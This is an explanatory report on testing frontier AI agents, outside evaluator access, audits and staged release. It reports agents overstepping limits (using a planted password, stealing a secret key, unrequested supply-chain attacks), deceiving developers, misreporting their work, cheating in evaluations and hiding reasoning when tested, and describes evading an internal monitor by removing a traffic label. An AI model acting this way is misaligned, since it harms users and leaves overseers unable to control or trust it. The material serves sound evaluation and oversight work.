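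The company can use the strict filter for people it does not know and the ordinary filter for named laboratory staff whose work it understands. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, which it trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. However, someone who stole a staff member's password would face only the ordinary filter, so those accounts need better protection than the others.

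### Whether an agent stays within its task

Testers check an agent's conduct by giving it a legitimate task with an obstacle and a forbidden way around that obstacle. For example, the company could ask its agent to speed up a flood program after withholding a file the agent needs and leaving a colleague's password in a nearby folder. The agent passes if it reports the missing file and fails if it uses the password, even when the program then runs perfectly.

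OpenAI ran several tests of this kind, mostly without its production safeguards. The table gives the share of runs in which each model failed.

| Situation | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command as unsafe | Repeating the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets an access error or a policy warning | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
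| A very hard hacking exercise has an off-limits service nearby that holds the answer | Attacking that service | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| The agent does office work in email, sales and similar programs | Causing harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Clear rules made more difference for the model that failed more often. OpenAI's instructions to the agents about when to ask for approval during office work reduced Sol's failure rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

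Planted obstacles cover only the faults that testers have thought of. To look for others, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had both models continue them, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious overreach, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks, so a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six flags a day.

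### Unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation

AISI's test of a pre-release version of Astra produced much less favourable results. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It wanted to see whether the agent would attempt a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The idea came from real cases, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of AISI's tests in July. This time other models imitated every tool and website, so the agent could not reach a real system. The test ran with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

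According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

OpenAI's system card, published before AISI announced its result on 28 September, gave a lower count from the same evaluation, 60 of 499 runs (12%). Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why the figures differ. The system card also reports that the count fell to 2 of 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds. An operator should therefore write down the limits of a task even when they seem obvious. But a rate of 0.4% would still mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 such runs, so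 written limits cannot replace a closed sandbox.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Operators can fix part of this problem by automatically refusing any such request.

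Astra did far better than Sol on OpenAI's tests and far worse on AISI's. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of its hacking exercise, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave nearby services alone without learning that a stranger's open-source project is also off limits. It may also have acted more freely because it suspected that AISI's environment was simulated. Either way, a score of 0% on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another, and developers should have outsiders design some of the test situations.

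Capability tests can also provide evidence about conduct. Axios reports that in July AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action towards the goal as cheating. It reads transcripts by hand to find such cases, and warns that more capable models may try harder to hide them.

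### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI announced its result, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

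Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had also reduced "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. An agent that has learned to keep going when a tool breaks may well also try to get around access restrictions. Developers should therefore repeat the conduct tests whenever they train a model to be more persistent.

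The decision shows that conduct tests can stop a commercially important release. The press reports give no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. The decision would be more informative if OpenAI had published in advance the standard the model had to meet. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with what it described as stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards address misuse, so they do not show whether OpenAI had corrected the deception and overreach.

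Withholding a model from customers also does not protect the staff who already use it. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model has to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators look for deception and similar behaviour throughout a model's life, which would also cover models that a company never sells.

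### When a model recognises the test

A conduct test works best if the model believes the situation is real. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it believes nothing real is at stake. Small clues can be enough for a model to recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a staff member, despite AISI's precautions.

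Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it. In an early measurement from September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the share of runs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A year later, in its own test environments, Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%.

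The rate depends heavily on how artificial the test looks. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, so models also occasionally mistake real work for a test. These figures come from different models and settings and do not form a single trend, but Astra showed more awareness than the older model in both comparisons.

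#### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose the company runs 1,000 conduct tests and its agent misbehaves in 20 of them, or 2%. The agent recognises 600 of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. All 20 failures then fall among the other 400 tests, so its rate when it does not recognise a test is 5%. In general,

*u* = (*o* − *r* × *m*) / (1 − *r*),

where *o* is the observed rate of misbehaviour, *r* is the share of tests the model recognises, *m* is its rate of misbehaviour in those tests and *u* is its rate in the rest. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

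| Assumption | Rate when the test is unrecognised |
|---|---|
| The agent recognises 60% of tests and never misbehaves in them | 5% |
| It recognises 80%, but mentions this in only 60% | 10% |
| It recognises 60% and misbehaves in 1% of those | 3.5% |
| It recognises 60% and misbehaves in 3% of those, because it thinks they do not matter | 0.5% |

The calculation also assumes that the recognised tests are otherwise like the rest. If the agent mostly recognises the tests with the strongest temptations, the remaining 400 will be milder, and 5% will be too low for real work with strong temptations. If real work offers fewer temptations than any of the tests, 5% will be too high.

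The correction does not change an observed rate of zero, because zero divided by 0.4 is still zero. But recognition makes this result weaker evidence of a low failure rate. After 1,000 informative runs without a failure, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. If only 400 of the runs were informative, that limit rises to about 0.75%.

Sometimes the correction makes little difference. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). If Astra recognised half the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, its corrected rate would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. Astra would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the runs to conceal a rate as high as Sol's. Apollo still warned that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because awareness was high and the testing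 lasted only three days.

A more direct method is to count only the runs in which the model shows no sign of recognition. When OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. But this method detects recognition only when the model writes it down. Written reasoning can reveal a motive that the model's actions hide, but it is insufficient evidence because a model can leave out its real reasons. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating.

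The company can also make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. It could replay the students' requests from earlier months, adding one obstacle and replacing every password with a dummy. To check the realism of its own simulation, OpenAI showed a model pairs of genuine and simulated records and asked it to pick the genuine one. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not distinguish them. The company could run the same check on its replayed requests before relying on the agent's score.

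## Giving outside testers access

The company has hired a second evaluator for the independent assessment of the coding agent. How much the evaluator can learn depends on the access agreement, the contract that sets out what the company will provide. The two sides should sign it before the first test, since a company that has seen bad early results has little reason to offer more access.

### The terms of an agreement

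The table shows how the company and its evaluator might settle the main questions.

| Question | Term for the coding agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Two versions, each with a signed hash | The results describe a model that nobody will use |
| With or without safeguards? | A helpful-only checkpoint, plus the release candidate with its filters on | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
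| For how long? | 30 days, with time for a repair and a retest | Nobody outside checks the repair |
| With how much computing? | Six billion tokens, at up to one million a minute | The budget runs out before the agent reaches its limit |
| With what information? | The safeguards' design, the company's own test results and interviews with staff | The evaluator misses a weak point the company knows about |
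| Where do the tests run? | In the company's closed sandboxes | An agent without safeguards escapes from a weaker one |
| Who sees the results first? | The head of security, on the same day if a fault is serious; the board sees the full report | A manager with a deadline softens the findings |
| Who may publish? | The evaluator, after ten working days for corrections and narrow redactions | The company buries a bad result |
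| Who may end access? | The company, for a written security reason; the evaluator may publish that it happened | The company stops a test that is going badly |

The token budget allows six attempts at each of the ten programs, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Using the full budget would take 100 hours at one million tokens a minute, but almost 42 days at 100,000 a minute. A company could therefore promise a generous budget and still make the test impossible by setting a low rate limit.

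The evaluator also needs complete transcripts, because an agent can reach the right result and still make a huge mistake on the way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight.

Testers who attack a company's systems may also worry about being sued. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour" clause, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, evaluators may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

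### Queries, internals and documents

In a January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability of each token, and lets testers train the model on their own examples. White-box access covers everything, including activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and gradients (how small changes to each weight would change the model's output). The paper defines three overall access levels by combining the kind of model access with the information and time testers are given.

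| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints, including helpful-only ones, with filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, performance of the safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds further training, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 | Large gains in capability |
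| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 | Models whose release depends on the results |

Token probabilities can save a great deal of testing. Suppose the agent gives a particular forbidden answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester who can only send requests needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With token probabilities, the tester can instead multiply them along the answer:

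*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If each token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 71%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.1%. A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate this from a single pass. This method measures only one wording of the answer, and it works less well for a model that reasons at length first, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning. An evaluator could also use the same data to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which is a drawback for the developer.

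White-box access can uncover faults that queries almost never reveal. If someone planted a backdoor in the agent through the university's programming tasks, a tester limited to queries would have to stumble on the exact trigger to see it. Even the full training data might not help the tester find it. But the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models. According to the January paper, no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one.

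Outside testers can use documents and interviews with staff to answer a different set of questions, such as whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts. For its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. A statement from the company is a much weaker substitute. When METR tested one OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own, but METR could not check this.

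The January paper considers AL2 feasible for developers today. AL2 is a sensible choice for the coding agent because the evaluator could train the agent further while the company kept the weights. The paper also proposes the three levels as an interpretation of the EU code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and accepts that others may read the code differently.

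### What an audit can assure

An auditor tests a model and also checks whether the company does what it claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

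Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In the example, an AAL-1 audit might correctly report that the agent's filters block attack requests sent through the API. But it could miss an internal tool that lets the company's engineers use the agent without filters, because nobody told the auditors about it. An AAL-2 audit would be more likely to find the tool.

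Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding about the coding agent would lapse if the agent got a new checkpoint or a new tool.

Several coauthors work for organisations that would do such audits, including Apollo Research and METR, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in seeing demand grow. Partly for that reason, their proposal for a separate body that checks auditors and can withdraw their accreditation seems essential. Without one, a company could choose whichever auditor asked the fewest questions and still advertise the result.

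### What government testers get

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's testing centre, now CAISI, access to new models before and after release. They later renegotiated these agreements, and on 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of their own. The centre has reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers have supplied models with reduced safeguards for this work. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

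Leadership turnover and a small budget limit CAISSI's capacity. The Associated Press reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now acting director. The centre's entire budget is $10 million a year. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in API credits for AI-assisted analysis, equal to 4% of that budget.

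The public also learns far less from CAISSI, which has stopped publishing, than from its British counterpart, UK AISI. UK AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced the model. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks without being asked to, which embarrassed OpenAI. But UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill as much as CAISSI does, and it sometimes gets little time for testing. It and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

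In September 2026 City AM, a London newspaper, reported that the US government had asked for its agencies to test new models first. A government might want this so that it can repair any unknown flaws a model finds in the government's own systems before anyone else hears of them. But two agencies can test the same model through an API at the same time. If each needs 20 working days, testing in sequence takes eight weeks instead of four, and a developer in a hurry would probably shorten the second test.

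The executive order's 30-day window could have the same effect. If American officials had a model to themselves for those 30 days, AISI would get it no earlier than the first trusted partners. This would delay the body that publishes its findings and give priority to one with too few resources to test every model promptly. It would be better for both to start testing at the same time, with AISI withholding details of any previously unknown flaw until the owner of the affected system has fixed it.

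### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices and on its computers, with roughly the access of an employee who assesses the same risks. Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two at each plant.

METR carried out the first trial at a frontier developer in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors its internal agents. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could have removed the label and avoided monitoring by changing a single setting. A separate bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, unmonitored. METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious"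 to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator with only API access would have been very unlikely to find it.

The investigation at OpenAI that summer had tighter limits. METR and Redwood planned two days on site and needed six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the infrastructure.

The September paper recommends that embedded evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the models' alignment both during and after training. Bad behaviour can increase partway through a training run and then disappear from view as the model learns to keep it out of its written reasoning, so a tester who sees only the final checkpoint may miss it.

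The paper also recommends that evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results, and a monitor that worked in March may not cover the tools agents use in June. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious unsolved problems would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

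#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. But in mid-October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited the agency's earlier report that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be free to disclose any limits on their access.

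Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Employee-like access therefore differs from white-box access, since METR could read an incident report without being able to examine the model's internals.

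Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and much broader access. Under OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other evaluators, access also depends on the assessment.

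METR published its first results from Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that finding even though Anthropic could have been expected to dislike it, so the ban on vetoes had some effect.

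METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That ambiguity makes METR's summary a poorer substitute for the evidence, so others have more reason to want to examine the evidence themselves.

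Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that a large bank has whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about continuous oversight of an entire company. The number matters less for a single question, since one person found the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

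### Who pays, who can end access and who can publish

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it model access and tokens. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A developer therefore cannot punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can still withhold the model access that METR needs for its assessments.

For-profit evaluators face both kinds of pressure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a good rule, but a firm that earns a tenth of its income from one developer may not think of itself as dependent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent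 work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

In the example, the company could pay the full fee into an account held by a third party before the tests begin. The evaluator would receive it on delivering a report, whatever the report concluded. Another problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters puts independence in doubt. The laboratory could partly address this by choosing the evaluator from three candidates the company proposes.

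A developer's right to end access can matter more than a tester's right to publish. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before its findings are published, which might persuade nervous companies to take part. But if companies used these clauses whenever the findings were bad, every published assessment would be favourable and the public would learn nothing from them. A company may have a good reason to cut off a tester, such as a stolen password, but the tester should still be free to publish the date access ended and the company's stated reason.

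Publication rights have improved since the spring. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, participating companies received private reports and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

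Government testers do not need a developer's money, but they can come under political pressure. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and funding. Both could happen. If CAISSI grew but still published nothing, its work would help the government make decisions without helping outsiders judge them. A rule requiring it to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release would protect its staff better than assurances of independence, because officials would have to break the rule openly to suppress a result.

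### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary. If a report describes how a tester got past a monitor, attackers can use the same method until the company repairs the monitor. Such reports may also end up in the training data of later models, which could learn from them how people test and monitor agents. Commercial secrets also deserve some protection, especially details of training methods. Rivals who copied those methods would speed up the race that many safety measures are meant to slow.

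Attackers also target outside evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used for public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and regards both events as near-misses. An evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target for theft, which is a good reason to keep sensitive material on the developers' own machines.

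Developers may also worry that an outside assessment could be used as evidence against them. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for an assessment therefore takes a legal risk that a rival can avoid by refusing. Agreed procedures for handling such court orders reduce this risk but cannot remove it, which is an argument for requiring assessments of every large developer.

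*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues against relying on confidential verdicts. Financial auditors check standardised claims with settled methods, but AI companies do not make such claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk, so an evaluator's conclusion is largely a judgement. If other researchers cannot see the evidence, they cannot correct that judgement or develop the standards that later audits would need.

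This objection to secrecy is strong for alignment and loss of control, but weaker where the test is well understood. If a competent outsider has confirmed that an agent broke into a program, the public can accept the finding without seeing the working attack. Justified redactions can also be temporary. The company in the example could give its board and the relevant regulator the full report at once, and agree to publish the redacted parts after a year unless it can show that they are still dangerous. Training details that would help a rival today may well be out of date by then.

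### Thirty days with the coding agent

Suppose the second evaluator starts on a Monday with a team of six, after the parties have signed the agreement and checked the ten programs. A 30-day period then contains 22 working days, slightly more than the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code.

| Days | What the evaluator does | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Checks both hashes, the accounts and the sandbox; confirms that the helpful-only checkpoint does not refuse | Repairs access problems within hours |
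| 3–5 | Adjusts its tools on separate practice tasks; two people begin attacking the release candidate's safeguards | Explains how the filters work |
| 6–14 | Runs six attempts at each of the ten programs; continues the attack on the safeguards | Keeps an engineer on call; receives serious findings the same day |
| 15–16 | Reads transcripts, repeats runs that failed because of broken tools and delivers preliminary findings | Checks the findings for factual errors |
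| 17–22 | Tests the agent's conduct, reads internal reports and interviews staff | Repairs the faults and supplies a new version with a new hash |
| 23–27 | Repeats the successful attacks on the new version, tries new ones and reruns a sample of the other tests | Changes nothing in the version under test |
| 28–30 | Writes the report, including what it could not test | Receives the report and begins its ten working days for corrections |

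The evaluator also runs harmless requests through the new version to check whether the repaired filters now block the laboratory's ordinary work. If the repair takes longer than six days, the company should extend the test. Otherwise there would be less time for the retest, and the company would benefit from the delay.

Developers often offer much less time. Evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, for instance. With five working days, the evaluator in the example would still need two to set up and one to report, leaving only two for testing.

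The capability result would be the first to become less reliable. In 48 hours of continuous running at a million tokens a minute, the agent could make fewer than three full attempts at each program. Suppose it has a 5% chance of breaking into each program on each attempt. It would stay below the company's threshold of two programs about 75% of the time with two attempts per program, but only about 21% of the time with six. A week's access would therefore make a dangerous agent much more likely to pass under the same threshold.

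The short test would similarly weaken the attack on the safeguards. In the 30-day plan, two people spend eight working days on it before the preliminary findings, or 128 hours in total. In the short test, they have 32 hours. If a universal jailbreak takes an average of 100 hours of work to find, and each hour has the same chance of success, the chance of finding one falls from about 72% to 27%.

The short test would also leave no time for a retest, so the company would fix any faults on its own and release a version that no outsider had examined. Internal documents would be of little use because the evaluator would barely have time to read them. A week can be enough to test a minor update to a model the evaluator already knows, when its tools and tasks are ready from the previous test. If the evaluator has only a week to test a new agent, it should focus on the abilities most likely to require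 protection and list everything else in its report as untested.

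## Releasing in stages

After 30 days with the second evaluator, the company knows how the coding agent behaves when six specialists test it, but not how it will behave with thousands of customers, some of whom will give it tasks no tester thought of. In a staged release, the developer gives access to successively larger groups and decides before each step whether to continue, wait or go back. A fault that the tests missed then harms fewer people before someone notices it.

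### The stages

The table shows a full sequence. Few developers use every stage, and many never reach the last one.

| Stage | Who gets access | What the developer watches | What permits the next step | What sends the release back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A few staff at first, then more | The agent's actions and written reasoning | The model passes its conduct tests and stays within its limits | A control incident, or a monitor that fails |
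| Expert testers | Outside evaluators and selected specialists | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Results stay below the threshold, or the protections work in a retest | A universal jailbreak |
| Trusted partners | Vetted organisations with a stated purpose | Real work, stolen accounts, useful requests that the filters block | Enough sessions without a serious failure; partners have repaired the flaws they found | Misuse of an account, or harm to an outsider |
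| Limited customers | A fixed number or percentage of ordinary users | Rare failures, complaints and attempted misuse | The failure rate stays below a limit set in advance | A rate above that limit |
| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms | The same, along with new jailbreaks | The developer would accept the model's use without any safeguards | A serious fault that the developer cannot quickly block |
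| Published weights | Anyone, permanently | Public reports of misuse | There is no further step | Nothing can |

A developer can close accounts, tighten filters or return to an older version until it publishes the model's weights. After that, anyone can keep a copy and train the safeguards away. Before publishing, the developer should therefore measure what the model can do after hostile training. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b. It trained a copy on biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High capability level. A developer also needs a safety margin, because attackers' tools will improve while the published model remains available.

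Before each stage begins, the company should write down the conditions for moving to the next one. "No serious problems in the first month" is a poor condition if hardly anyone used the agent that month, so the condition should include a minimum number of sessions. It should also define "serious".

### From GPT-2 to graded access

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and fake news. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied possible misuse. Cornell University researchers found that readers gave the full model's texts an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the previous version's 6.72.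 OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI published model weights at each step, so it could not have taken any of them back. It also did not control the timetable. In August 2019 two young researchers published their own model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2 and had taken about $50,000 worth of computing to train.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described release as a range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The options range from systems only the developer can use, through gradual release, access through a website, access through an API and downloadable weights, to systems where everything is open, including the training data. More closed options make misuse easier to control, but they concentrate power in the developer and make outside research harder. OpenAI staged the GPT-2 release by model size, while developers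 in 2026 mostly varied who could use a model and which requests it would answer.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave trusted partners access first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven other organisations as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. They were to use the model to secure widely used software before attackers had anything comparable. Nearly 50 partners took part at first, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

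In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws and the software industry needed time to prepare.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the successor model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passes risky questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying models to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted.

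Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident" in its safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and internal and outside teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. But outsiders cannot check confidence, so it is a poor release condition. A better one would have been a limit on the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of expert hours.

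Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, also have identical weights. The company could now widen access to one kind of request at a time. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, but it still passes requests for working exploits and penetration tests (authorised trial break-ins) to weaker models. Its cyber safeguards interrupt users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's did. Security staff and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1 through separate verification programmes, which are initially open only to people at US organisations.

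Anthropic has also given customers part of Mythos's ability without direct access to the model. Any company on its enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs. Customers cannot simply ask it for an attack program. This is a sensible intermediate step for a model that helps both defenders and attackers.

The next version, in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust, which may well be true because a more precise filter can let through more harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones. However, the number of blocks alone is not enough to confirm this.

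The main weakness of using one model for both versions is that Fable has all of Mythos's abilities. If a filter misses a dangerous request, the full model answers it.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed ten days before the directive, disclaims mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department acted under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, with no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

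The government was reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. In the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

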